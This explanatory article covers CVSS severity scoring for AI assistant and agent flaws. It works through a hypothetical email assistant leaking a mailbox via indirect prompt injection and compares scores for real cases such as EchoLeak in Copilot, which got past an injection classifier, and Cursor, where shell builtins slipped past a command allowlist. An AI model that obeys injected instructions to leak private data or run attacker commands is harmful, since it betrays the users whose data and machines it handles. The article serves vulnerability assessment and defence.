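# Rating the severity of AI and agent vulnerabilities: CVSS and the contextual alternatives

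## What does a CVSS score measure, and who sets it?

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is an open framework for describing the severity of security flaws in software, hardware or firmware. An assessor rates the flaw on a fixed list of properties, called metrics, and a published procedure converts the ratings into a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US-based non-profit that helps computer security incident response teams worldwide, owns and maintains the system. Software vendors publish CVSS scores in security advisories, public databases repeat them, and organisations use them to help decide which flaws to fix first.

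FIRST's own examples come from conventional computing, such as a crafted network packet that knocks out a service, a stolen administrator's password, or a web page with malicious content. Vendors and researchers now use the same scale for flaws in AI assistants. The harm from one of these flaws varies a great deal depending on whose assistant the attacker reaches, what data and tools it has, and how the organisation uses it. FIRST deliberately left most of this out of the score that vendors usually publish.

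### Agents, prompt injection and an email assistant

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. A tool is any external function the model can call, for instance to search a mailbox, open a file, run code or request a web page. An agent can give a bad answer, as a chatbot without tools can, but it can also send, delete or buy something with whatever permissions its user has granted it.

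Prompt injection is text that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. It is possible because a language model receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and the material it is working on as one run of text, with nothing that reliably separates the instructions from the material. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in content the model reads, such as a web page, a shared document or an email. The attacker then needs no access to the system, and the victim is usually the user the model was reading for.

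Suppose an email assistant reads its owner's incoming mail to summarise it and draft replies. A stranger sends a message containing text that the model mistakes for an instruction, and the assistant sends the stranger the contents of the mailbox. The attacker needs little more than the owner's email address. They don't need to steal a password, and the owner doesn't have to click a link because the assistant processes new mail automatically. The attack exposes private correspondence but doesn't alter the mail or stop the mailbox from working.

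### The base metrics

The base metrics cover the properties of a flaw that stay the same over time and across deployments. CVSS 3.1, the version before the current one, has eight base metrics. Four cover how hard the flaw is to exploit, three cover the damage, and one, Scope, covers where the damage occurs.

Attack Vector measures how close the attacker has to get. Network means they can be anywhere on the internet, Adjacent means they must be on the same local network or within radio range, Local means they need access to the machine itself, and Physical means they must touch the device. FIRST scores remote attacks higher because it assumes more people can carry them out. Anyone can send an email, so the assistant's flaw is rated Network.

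Attack Complexity covers conditions outside the attacker's control. The rating is Low if the attacker can expect the attack to succeed repeatedly, and High if the attacker must first put measurable effort into the particular target. Low is the natural choice for the assistant, but it assumes that the message works nearly every time, which isn't guaranteed with a language model.

Privileges Required is the level of access an attacker must already have, rated None, Low (roughly an ordinary user's) or High (roughly an administrator's). User Interaction is whether anyone other than the attacker must act for the attack to work, and version 3.1 allows only None or Required. The stranger has no account on the owner's system and needs nobody else to act, so both metrics are None.

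Scope records whether a flaw in something under one security authority harms something under another. Scope is Changed if it does and Unchanged if it doesn't. FIRST defines a security authority as a mechanism, such as an application, an operating system or a sandbox, that controls who may use which resources. A database that serves a single application counts as part of that application, even if the database has its own access controls. In the example, the assistant and the mailbox are assumed to form one product under one authority, so Scope is Unchanged.

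Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability describe the damage, and each is rated High, Low or None. Confidentiality is High when the attacker obtains everything the component holds, or only some of it but with direct and serious consequences, as with an administrator's password. A leaked mailbox is rated High for Confidentiality, None for Integrity because the attacker has not changed anything, and None for Availability because the attacker has not blocked the use of anything.

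Assessors also make two assumptions that raise base scores. They assume that the attacker knows the target well, including its default defences. If an attack works only in a certain configuration, they also assume that the product is configured that way. For example, if the assistant processed new mail automatically only after its owner turned that feature on, the assessor would rate the flaw with the feature on, however few owners use it.

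In CVSS shorthand, the ratings form a line of abbreviations called a vector. The email assistant's vector begins with AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N for the four exploitability ratings, continues with S:U for the unchanged Scope, and ends with C:H/I:N/A:N for the damage. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include the vector, so that others can see how the score was calculated.

### From ratings to a number

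Every rating except Scope has a constant. Scope selects between two variants of the formula, and a Changed Scope also raises the constants for Low and High privileges.

| Metric | Rating for the email assistant | Constant | Constants for the other ratings (Scope Unchanged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | 0.85 | Physical 0.2, Local 0.55, Adjacent 0.62 |
| Attack Complexity | Low | 0.77 | High 0.44 |
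| Privileges Required | None | 0.85 | Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction | None | 0.85 | Required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality | High | 0.56 | Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity | None | 0 | Low 0.22, High 0.56 |
| Availability | None | 0 | Low 0.22, High 0.56 |

The exploitability part is the product of the first four constants and a scaling factor:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

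The impact part starts from a sub-score that combines the three kinds of damage. The formula multiplies together what remains of each after the attack and subtracts the product from 1, so that a second or third kind of damage adds less than the first did:

Impact sub-score = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) = 0.56

Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

The sum is 7.482. CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, which makes the base score 7.5.

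FIRST also provides optional verbal ratings: None for 0.0, Low from 0.1 to 3.9, Medium from 4.0 to 6.9, High from 7.0 to 8.9 and Critical from 9.0 to 10.0. The leaking assistant is therefore rated High. All four exploitability metrics already have their largest constants in this example, so only greater damage could raise the score. If the attacker could also rewrite and delete everything in the mailbox, the score would be 9.8. Changing one judgement is enough to lower the flaw's rating. An assessor who decided that the owner must first ask for a summary would choose Required for User Interaction and get a score of 6.5, which is Medium.

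The constants in the CVSS formula come from expert judgement, not measurement. The CVSS Special Interest Group, the FIRST committee behind the standard, recorded the metric values of real vulnerabilities and used its judgement to place each one in a severity group. It then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until the results matched those groups reasonably well. The committee accepted deviations of 0.5, so, according to FIRST, a combination of metric values that the experts expected to be High may score anywhere between 6.6 and 9.3. The score is best read as a ranking of severity. A flaw that scores 8 is not twice as bad as one that scores 4, and a gap of two or three tenths means very little.

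### Threat, environmental and supplemental metrics

The current CVSS specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), has three groups of metrics in addition to those that determine the base score.

The threat group has one metric, Exploit Maturity, which lowers the score if nobody has reported attacks or released tools that make them easy. An organisation uses the environmental metrics to override base ratings that do not fit its deployment and to state how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter for the system. The supplemental metrics (Safety, Automatable, Provider Urgency, Recovery, Value Density and Vulnerability Response Effort) add information but never change the score.

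Value Density describes how much an attacker gains from one successful attack. FIRST gives the example of a single email client, which is "diffuse", and a central email server, which is "concentrated". A similar question is worth asking about any AI assistant, but a vendor could mark the email assistant either way without changing the CVSS score.

The vendor, or a third party on its behalf, rates the base metrics and may add supplemental ones. The organisation that uses the product rates the threat and environmental metrics, because only it knows its own deployment. FIRST therefore asks publishers to label each score with the metric groups it uses: CVSS-B for base metrics alone, CVSS-BT for base and threat, CVSS-BE for base and environmental, and CVSS-BTE for all three. An unlabelled score such as 7.5 in a headline or an advisory is nearly always a CVSS-B score.

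### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST released CVSS version 4.0 on November 1, 2023. The summary of changes on its page *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* opens with a reminder that CVSS is more than the base score. Only the changes to the base metrics and the method of calculation can alter a published base score.

CVSS version 4.0 splits the old Attack Complexity metric into two. Attack Complexity now covers only defences that the attacker must overcome, such as a protection against memory exploits or a secret key. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers conditions that the attack depends on but that nobody created for security. FIRST's examples are a race condition, where the attacker must act within a brief window and may need several attempts, and an attack that works only from a position on the network path between victim and server.

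User Interaction now has three values: None, Passive and Active. Passive applies when a user does something ordinary and involuntarily sets off the attack, such as visiting a website that an attacker has altered. Active applies when a user takes a specific, conscious step, such as importing a file in a particular way or dismissing a security warning. An owner who asks the email assistant for the morning's summary seems to fall under Passive. In version 3.1, both that request and dismissing a warning count as Required.

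Version 4.0 replaces Scope with two sets of damage ratings, one for the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and one for any subsequent system beyond it. Under version 3.1, an assessor who set Scope to Changed still had only one set to fill in, and had to base it on whichever component was harmed most. If the email assistant could also post in the company's chat service, version 4.0 would rate a false message there under the subsequent system's Integrity, separately from the leak of the mailbox.

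In version 4.0, FIRST also dropped the formula for calculating scores. The committee sorted about 15 million combinations of base, threat and environmental ratings into 270 groups of comparable severity. It asked experts to compare representatives of the groups, and used the comparisons to rank all 270 from least to most severe. Experts then chose where in the ranking each severity band should begin, so that the bands would stay compatible with version 3. Finally, the committee spread the groups over the scores available within each band.

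To score a flaw, one first finds its group. Six characteristics determine it, and on each of them 0 is the most severe level. The email assistant, if it needs no user interaction, has the following levels:

- 0 for reach, since the attack comes over the network and needs no privileges and no user;
- 0 for obstacles, since Attack Complexity is Low and Attack Requirements are None;
- 1 for harm to the vulnerable system, since Confidentiality is High but Integrity is not;
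- 2 for harm to subsequent systems, since there is none;
- 0 for Exploit Maturity, since a missing rating counts as the worst case;
- 0 for the combination of damage and the organisation's requirements, again because a missing requirement counts as High.

The specification pairs the levels for harm to the vulnerable system with the levels for requirements, and only five combinations can occur, so there are 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3, or 270, groups. FIRST keeps each group's score in a lookup file for its reference calculator. The worst vector in a group receives that score, and milder vectors receive slightly less, in proportion to how many single-step changes separate them from the worst one. The assistant's vector is mild for its group. Another vector in the group could combine the same loss of confidentiality with a complete loss of availability and some loss of integrity, which is three steps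 worse on harm to the vulnerable system alone.

The ranking now rests on a more systematic comparison by experts than the old formula did, but their judgement still decides the order. The default for an unspecified security requirement has also changed, from Medium in version 3.1 to High in version 4.0. An organisation using version 3.1 can therefore raise a score by setting the requirement to High, while in version 4.0 specifying it can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

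### Severity is one part of risk

Severity is how bad exploitation of a flaw would be. Risk also includes how likely exploitation is and how much it would harm a particular organisation. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) says that the base score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. FIRST's specification lists factors outside CVSS, including regulatory requirements, the number of customers a flaw affects, financial losses from a breach and damage to reputation. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* says that base scores describe "system-agnostic, worst-case severity".

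The two are less separate than those statements suggest, because CVSS already includes some likelihood. Attack Vector is a base metric, and FIRST scores remote attacks higher because more people could attempt them, which is a reason about likelihood. Exploit Maturity explicitly measures how likely an attack is. The likelihood these metrics capture is generic and would be the same for every user of the product. CVSS has much less room for what is specific to one user.

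Suppose a company gives the email assistant to a trainee, whose mailbox holds lunch arrangements and course material, and to its chief lawyer, whose mailbox holds the terms of an unannounced merger. The base score is correctly 7.5 for both, because a base score assumes a reasonable worst case across all deployments, and the lawyer's mailbox is such a case. The company could use the environmental metrics to lower the trainee's score, but it would have to do that work itself.

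### CVE records and the National Vulnerability Database

Three institutions are involved between the discovery of a flaw and the score that most people see. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public catalogue that gives each flaw an identifier, and a single entry is also called a CVE. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is authorized to assign these identifiers. Many CNAs are software vendors, which assign them for flaws in their own products. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) belongs to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to MeriTalk's *NIST Wants to Modernize National Vulnerability Database for AI Age*, the NVD automatically takes in new CVE records within an hour of publication, and its analysts then add further information. NIST calls this step enrichment.

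Enrichment used to include a severity score from NIST's own analysts, and NIST says it aimed to analyse every CVE. It dropped that aim in April 2026, after struggling with the workload for over two years. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) quotes NIST attributing the change to a 263% rise in CVE submissions between 2020 and 2025. The Record (2026) reported that submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier.

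NIST now enriches only CVEs that meet certain criteria, such as affecting software that US Executive Order 14028 defines as critical. The rest still appear in the database, labeled "Not Scheduled". NIST moved much of its backlog of unenriched CVEs from before March 1, 2026 into the same category, though users can write to NIST and ask it to enrich a particular one. The Hacker News (2026) also reported that NIST no longer routinely provides its own severity score if the CNA has already given one.

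Users have to rely on the CNA's score for "Not Scheduled" entries, as ThaiCERT's *NIST Adjusts Vulnerability Database Policy to Focus on High-Risk Threats* points out. NIST has conceded that it could miss some high-risk flaws this way. For an AI product, the public score will often be the vendor's own rating. Under the old practice, readers could compare that rating with a second one from analysts who had no commercial interest in the product. Outsiders can still use the published vector to check the vendor's reasoning metric by metric, if the flaw is described in enough detail.

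The NVD has also begun to display version 4.0 data, as NIST announced in *NVD CVSS v4.0 Official Support*. One page can therefore show scores from two versions that use different methods. The prefix of each vector, CVSS:3.1 or CVSS:4.0, identifies the version.

In August 2026 NIST published a request for information on modernising the NVD for an age of AI, with comments due by October 13. NIST asks whether current severity scoring systems are sufficient for an AI-driven environment, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026). MeriTalk reports that NIST also asks about using AI to set priorities by context while keeping the process open to audit. NIST has already started work on V-etalon, an AI tool to help with enrichment, according to its *Shaping the NVD for the Future*. Such a tool might well enrich records faster than analysts can, but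 it could not determine whether the mailbox connected to an assistant belongs to a trainee or to the chief lawyer, because no CVE record contains that information.

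## What CVSS scores have prompt injection and agent flaws been given?

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot closely resembles the example of the leaking email assistant. Copilot is the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, and it draws on its user's mail and documents when it answers. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, who named the flaw EchoLeak, told Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot leak data by sending the user a single email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reported that the attacker could extract anything in Copilot's context, meaning the material it had gathered for its answer, without relying on any specific user behaviour. Microsoft finalised a fix in May and published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 on June 11, 2025.

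EchoLeak has two public CVSS 3.1 scores, both listed in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Microsoft, acting as the CNA, scored it 9.3 (Critical). The NVD's analysts scored it 7.5 (High), using the same vector worked out earlier for the email assistant. Microsoft and the NVD agree that the attack comes over the network, has low complexity, and needs neither privileges nor user interaction, and that the loss of confidentiality is High. They differ on Scope, which Microsoft rated Changed and the NVD rated Unchanged, and on Integrity, which Microsoft rated Low and the NVD rated None.

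Each of these two choices raises the score by about a point:

| Scope | Integrity | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | 7.5 (the NVD's score) |
| Unchanged | Low | 8.2 |
| Changed | None | 8.6 |
| Changed | Low | 9.3 (Microsoft's score) |

The Low rating for Integrity lifts the impact sub-score from 0.56 to 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) = 0.6568. A Changed Scope then brings in the other variant of the formula, which is steeper and multiplies the total by 1.08:

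Impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)^15 = 4.717

Base score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29, rounded up to 9.3

In its one-sentence public description of EchoLeak, Microsoft says that an unauthorized attacker can disclose information over a network, and doesn't mention any alteration of data. An analyst with only that sentence has no reason to rate Integrity above None. Scope depends on whether Copilot and the mail and files it reads fall under one security authority or several. The email assistant example was scored on the assumption that there was one, while Microsoft evidently decided there were several. An outsider can't easily check which is right without knowing how the service is built.

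The agreement on Attack Complexity is a little surprising, because the attack Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* had to get past several defences, including Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and a feature that removes links. A Low rating is defensible in version 3.1, since assessors assume that the attacker knows the target's defences, and the attack may work repeatedly once someone has found a way through. In version 4.0, Attack Complexity is specifically about overcoming defences, so an assessor could more easily argue for High.

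Microsoft's full vector also ends in E:U/RL:O/RC:C. These are temporal metrics, the version 3.1 counterpart of the threat group. E:U means that exploit code is unproven, and it multiplies the base score by 0.91. RL:O means that an official fix exists, and it multiplies the score by 0.95. RC:C means that the vendor has confirmed the flaw, and it leaves the score unchanged. Microsoft's own values therefore lower EchoLeak's score from 9.3 (Critical) to 8.1 (High).

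### Other data leaks from Copilot

Information disclosure flaws in Microsoft's Copilot products have received quite different scores. *CVE-2025-53774* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists a score of 6.5 (Medium) for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot BizChat published on August 7, 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) and *CVE-2025-59286* (2025) each list a score of 9.3 for flaws published on October 9, one in Word Copilot and one in Copilot Chat.

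There may be good technical reasons for the gap between 6.5 and 9.3. The NVD's vector for EchoLeak also gives 6.5 if it is changed to require either some action by the victim or an ordinary user account for the attacker. But the description of the BizChat flaw only repeats its title, and the descriptions of the two October flaws are identical. None of the three descriptions identifies the data at stake or how an attacker could reach it, so a customer would have very little information for adjusting these scores to its own deployment.

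### Coding agents

A coding agent reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands, usually on the developer's computer or on a server that builds and tests the software. An attacker who gains control of the agent will likely run their own code on that machine.

On August 12, 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot and Microsoft's programming environment, Visual Studio. The record links to a write-up that attributes the flaw to prompt injection. Microsoft titled it "Remote Code Execution Vulnerability", but the description says that the attacker can execute code "locally".

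Both words can be correct, because the attacker may be far away while the attack takes effect through something the developer does on their own machine. FIRST's version 3.1 specification allows a Local rating in this situation, for example when an attacker tricks a user into opening a malicious document. Microsoft accordingly rated Attack Vector as Local, User Interaction as Required, and all three kinds of damage as High, which gives a score of 7.8. The NVD's copy of the record, available from GCVE (2025), shows that the NVD's analysts examined the flaw and added no score of their own. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) shows that Microsoft's temporal ratings lower the score to 6.8, which is Medium.

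The two exploitability ratings lowered this flaw's score considerably. For the same damage, it would have scored 8.8 with a Network attack vector, 8.4 with no user interaction required, and 9.8 with both changes.

On January 14, 2026, GitHub published a flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, as CVE-2026-22708. In one mode, the agent ran commands from an approved list without asking. However, some commands built into the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, were not checked against the list. An attacker could use prompt injection to run these commands and change settings that the approved commands relied on. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the list made the attack easier because it automatically approved the commands the attacker needed.

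GitHub, as the CNA, gave CVE-2026-22708 a score of 7.2 under CVSS 4.0, and the NVD gave it 9.8 under version 3.1. These scores are not directly comparable, because GitHub's includes a threat metric. Its vector ends in E:U, which means that Exploit Maturity is Unreported. NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* correctly labels the 7.2 as CVSS-BT, but the CVE record, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, stores it in a field called "baseScore". Without the threat metric, the same vector scores 9.2, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026).

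On a like-for-like comparison, both scorers considered the flaw Critical. GitHub also set Exploit Maturity, which FIRST leaves to the organisations that use a product, and did so on the day of publication, when the value is most likely to go out of date soon. A company that copied the 7.2 into its own system would keep the lower score even after someone released an exploit.

GitHub and the NVD still differ on how difficult the attack is. GitHub rated Attack Complexity High and Attack Requirements Present, while the NVD rated Attack Complexity Low. GitHub gave no reason in the record. The need for the automatic mode shouldn't be the reason, since assessors are supposed to assume the vulnerable configuration. The CVSS version also affects the score. If the NVD had also rated Attack Complexity High, its version 3.1 score would have dropped from 9.8 to 8.1, about a point below GitHub's version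 4.0 score.

A flaw in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has a CVSS 3.1 score of 10.0, the maximum, in OSV's database of open-source vulnerabilities (*GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, 2026). Many projects run the tool in headless (unattended) mode, for example to review code that strangers submit. Google reported in an advisory on April 24, 2026 that in this mode the tool automatically trusted the configuration files in the folder it was working on. An outsider who could supply such a file could run code on the server running the tool. The security company Novee Security, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), said the code ran before the agent's protective sandbox had started.

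The advisory covers a second weakness. In a permissive mode, the agent ignored its user's detailed list of allowed commands, which could lead to code execution through prompt injection. The CVE that Google published on June 24, two months after the advisory, describes only the configuration files. The Gemini CLI score is therefore for an agent flaw that attackers can exploit without manipulating the language model, which hardly makes it a prompt injection flaw.

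Google used version 4.0 for the CVE and again arrived at 10.0, the maximum score, according to MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026). The vector includes one supplemental metric, Provider Urgency, which Google set to Clear. In FIRST's specification, Clear is the lowest of four levels and means that the provider sees no urgency. Google may have chosen it because the fix was already two months old.

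INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) also lists a much lower score, 7.8 under version 3, beside Google's 10.0. Action1's *CVE-2026-12537* gives the exploitability ratings that go with the 7.8 as Local attack vector, Low complexity, no privileges and Required user interaction. In version 3.1, those ratings produce 7.8 only if Scope is Unchanged and the confidentiality, integrity and availability impacts are all High. Microsoft used the same vector for GitHub Copilot. The 7.8 probably comes from the NVD, though neither page names the scorer.

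### Infrastructure for agents

The software that connects agents to other systems can also have flaws. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for linking language models to outside tools and data, and mcp-remote is a program that lets an AI application on a user's computer connect to a remote MCP server. A malicious server could run commands on the machine of anyone who connected to it through mcp-remote. JFrog, a software company and CNA, published this flaw as CVE-2025-6514 on July 9, 2025 and scored it 9.6, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025). Intruder's *CVE-2025-6514* lists only JFrog's score and gives the NVD status as "Deferred".

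Semantic Kernel is a Microsoft toolkit for building agents. Before version 1.39.4 of its Python edition, an attacker could run code through the filter function of a component that stores data in memory for an agent to search. GCVE (2026) dates the CVE record, CVE-2026-26030, to February 19, 2026, and lists GitHub as the CNA. This is the only flaw here scored as requiring the attacker to have an account, though an account with ordinary privileges is enough.

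The scorers of the Semantic Kernel flaw all used the same vector but did not all publish the same score. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) shows a score of 10 in the CVE record. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-26030* reports a NIST score of 9.9, and Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26030* gives the same score. The formula yields 9.89, so 9.9 is correct and the 10 looks like a rounding error. The difference has no practical effect, but it shows why FIRST wants publishers to include the vector. Microsoft's entry also gives a temporal score of 8.6, lists exploitation as unlikely, and labels the flaw "Important", a level from Microsoft's separate rating system.

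The table below splits the vectors for the six main cases into their parts. In version 3.1 vectors, Scope comes between the other two groups and is written S:C for Changed or S:U for Unchanged. In version 4.0, AT stands for Attack Requirements, and the damage ratings begin with V for the vulnerable system or S for subsequent systems. The table omits Microsoft's temporal ratings, GitHub's threat metric for Cursor and Google's Provider Urgency. The last Gemini CLI vector is the reconstructed one.

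| Flaw and date | Scorer | CVSS version | Exploitability | Scope | Damage | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 11, 2025 | Microsoft | 3.1 | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N | Changed | C:H/I:L/A:N | 9.3 |
| EchoLeak | NVD | 3.1 | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N | Unchanged | C:H/I:N/A:N | 7.5 |
| mcp-remote, July 9, 2025 | JFrog | 3.1 | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R | Changed | C:H/I:H/A:H | 9.6 |
| GitHub Copilot, August 12, 2025 | Microsoft | 3.1 | AV:L/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R | Unchanged | C:H/I:H/A:H | 7.8 |
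| Cursor, January 14, 2026 | GitHub | 4.0 | AV:N/AC:H/AT:P/PR:N/UI:N | Not used | VC:H/VI:H/VA:H/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N | 9.2 |
| Cursor | NVD | 3.1 | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N | Unchanged | C:H/I:H/A:H | 9.8 |
| Semantic Kernel, February 19, 2026 | GitHub, NVD, Microsoft | 3.1 | AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N | Changed | C:H/I:H/A:H | 9.9 |
| Gemini CLI, advisory of April 24, 2026 | Google | 3.1 | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N | Changed | C:H/I:H/A:H | 10.0 |
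| Gemini CLI, CVE of June 24, 2026 | Google | 4.0 | AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N | Not used | VC:H/VI:H/VA:H/SC:H/SI:H/SA:H | 10.0 |
| Gemini CLI | Probably the NVD | 3.1 | AV:L/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R | Unchanged | C:H/I:H/A:H | 7.8 |

### Code execution and the misuse of legitimate access

Except for EchoLeak, all of these flaws let an attacker run code on someone's machine or interfere with the commands that run there, and every scorer rated them High for Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability. CVSS assessors have long experience with this kind of compromise. An attacker who can run code on a computer can generally read its files, change them and stop it from working, largely regardless of whether they got in through an AI agent or a faulty web form.

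The scorers also assigned these flaws to existing categories of software weakness. A CVE record normally lists one or more entries from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of weakness types. The records for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and mcp-remote list forms of command injection, in which a program passes on hostile text as part of a command. Google classified the Gemini CLI flaw as improper input validation. Even EchoLeak is listed under a general category for injection, so someone who searches CVE records by weakness type won't find the prompt injection cases in one place.

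EchoLeak is harder to fit into CVSS because the attacker didn't run any code. Copilot was allowed to read the mail and documents, but it did so on the attacker's behalf. The researcher Simon Willison calls the combination that makes this possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Each of the three is an ordinary feature of a useful assistant. An assessor has to decide whether the assistant crossed a security boundary when it used its own permissions, and whether steering the assistant counts as altering anything. Microsoft's ratings imply that the answer to both questions is yes, while the NVD's imply that it is no.

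The disagreement over the coding agents was about how the attacker gets in, while the one over EchoLeak was about what the attacker does once inside. This contrast is weak evidence of a general pattern, because EchoLeak is the only data leak here with two published vectors. The other Copilot leaks scored from 6.5 to 9.3, which fits the idea that data leaks are harder to score consistently, but the flaws themselves may have been different.

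### The discount for local tools

GitHub Copilot's flaw scored 7.8 and mcp-remote's scored 9.6, although both let a remote attacker run code on a user's computer with some help from the user. The scores differ because of two metrics, Attack Vector and Scope. If Microsoft had rated the Copilot flaw's Attack Vector as Network, the score would have been 8.8. Rating its Scope as Changed too would have raised the score to 9.6, the same as mcp-remote's.

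The Local rating makes sense for a traditional program that opens a file, because the attacker has to get the file to the victim and persuade them to open it, which limits how many people the attack can reach. It makes less sense for an agent that fetches web pages, bug reports and other people's code as part of its normal work, because the agent does much of the delivery itself. How to score such agents is a matter of interpretation, and the two scores for Gemini CLI suggest that assessors haven't settled it. An organisation that fixes Critical flaws first would treat the Gemini CLI flaw as an emergency under Google's score, but would put it in the next group down under the other.

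### Do vendors score their own flaws lower?

Vendors did not generally give the lower score in these cases, even though they have a commercial interest in low scores. Microsoft's score for EchoLeak is 1.8 points above the NVD's, and Google's score for Gemini CLI is 2.2 points above the other version 3 score. Microsoft and the NVD agree on the score for Semantic Kernel. The CNA's score is lower only for Cursor, by 0.6 points once the threat metric is removed, and that CNA was GitHub, not the company that makes the editor.

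One plausible explanation is that vendors know things about their products that outsiders don't. The NVD's analysts work from publicly available information, according to a notice on their pages, and may miss damage that the vendor left out of its description. A handful of flaws can't establish how vendors behave in general. These are also only flaws that somebody decided to publish, and a vendor that wanted to play down a problem in a cloud service could more easily leave it unpublished than give it a low score.

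### Why published CVEs are a selected sample

The record for EchoLeak has the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" and gives no version number for the affected product. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could fix the flaw without customers installing anything, and it finished the patch before publishing the CVE. This is normal for cloud software. Microsoft says in *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* that it updates its cloud services continually, often without any action by customers. A vendor can fix a leak in a hosted assistant this way and never assign a CVE. But users of Cursor or Semantic Kernel have to install a new version themselves, so the vendor must at least tell them that one exists.

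Public records therefore probably overstate the share of flaws in downloaded tools, which often end in code execution, and understate the share of leaks from hosted assistants, which scorers seem to find harder to score. Published cases also reflect what researchers look for. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) assessed the EchoLeak, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Gemini CLI flaws within three days of each CVE's publication and recorded no known exploitation of any of them.

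Counts of security advisories give a wider view, though they have the same bias towards open projects. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, compiled such counts for its 2026 report on the state of agentic AI security and governance. It tracked 53 agent projects, of which 28 were coding agents. Help Net Security lists the five with the most advisories:

| Project | Security advisories |
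|---|---|
| n8n, a workflow platform | 57 |
| Claude Code | 22 |
| AutoGPT | 15 |
| Dify | 13 |
| Roo-Code | 11 |

A project may have a high count because it has more users, attracts more researchers or publishes more openly, rather than because it is less secure. Many advisories concern ordinary faults in the software around the model. Seven of the projects OWASP surveyed release updates at least daily, which gives them many chances to introduce and fix flaws, and makes it hard to keep a list of affected versions up to date.

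The counts also depend heavily on which projects are included and when the advisories are counted. *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks* (Ristig and Hill, 2026) reports more than 255 published advisories for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that browses the web, manages files and runs code on its user's computer. OpenClaw's count is more than twice the total for OWASP's five leading projects, so OWASP either didn't include OpenClaw or counted before most of its advisories appeared.

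Many of OpenClaw's flaws have no CVE identifier because, as Ristig and Hill explain, its disclosures arrive faster than the CVE process can handle them. Most tools that companies use to track and patch vulnerabilities search by CVE, so these flaws may never appear on a company's dashboard. This can happen even with a severity score. The Gemini CLI flaw was scored 10.0 in April but had no CVE until late June, so these tools could not have found it by CVE before then.

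## Do the CVSS metrics fit an AI agent, and do assessors apply them alike?

The scorers who disagreed about EchoLeak, Cursor and Gemini CLI all used FIRST's definitions. FIRST wrote those definitions with conventional software in mind, so assessors have to rate agents by analogy, and several metrics allow more than one reasonable analogy.

### Attack Vector

Network is the obvious rating if the email assistant is a cloud service. But the assistant could also be a program on the owner's laptop that reads messages already stored there. An assessor could then compare the hostile email to a malicious document that a user is tricked into opening, which FIRST rates as Local. A Local rating lowers the score from 7.5 to 6.2, or to 5.5 if the assessor also decides that the owner has to act.

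The analogy fails if the assistant reads new mail by itself. The stranger has no access to the laptop and doesn't need to trick anyone, so FIRST's reasons for a Local rating don't apply. Network seems the better choice, even for a program on a laptop.

Assessors disagreed about how to apply CVSS metrics long before there were AI agents. Flashpoint's *Understanding CVSSv2 and CVSSv3* describes how version 3 reclassified attacks through files, such as a malicious PDF, from network to local, even if the attacker is remote. The CVSS committee's reason was that the attacker's path runs through a user who opens a file, not through the network layer.

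### User Interaction

If the assistant reads new mail only when its owner asks for a summary, the owner takes part in the attack without knowing it. FIRST gives a similar example of Passive interaction in version 4.0, in which a user runs an application that calls a malicious program planted earlier. FIRST also counts participation by a process that a user started.

A standing instruction is harder to rate. If the owner once told the assistant to summarise the mail at eight every morning, a user started the process, but nobody does anything on the day of the attack. A daily schedule looks more like configuration than participation, and assessors have to assume the vulnerable configuration, so None is the better rating.

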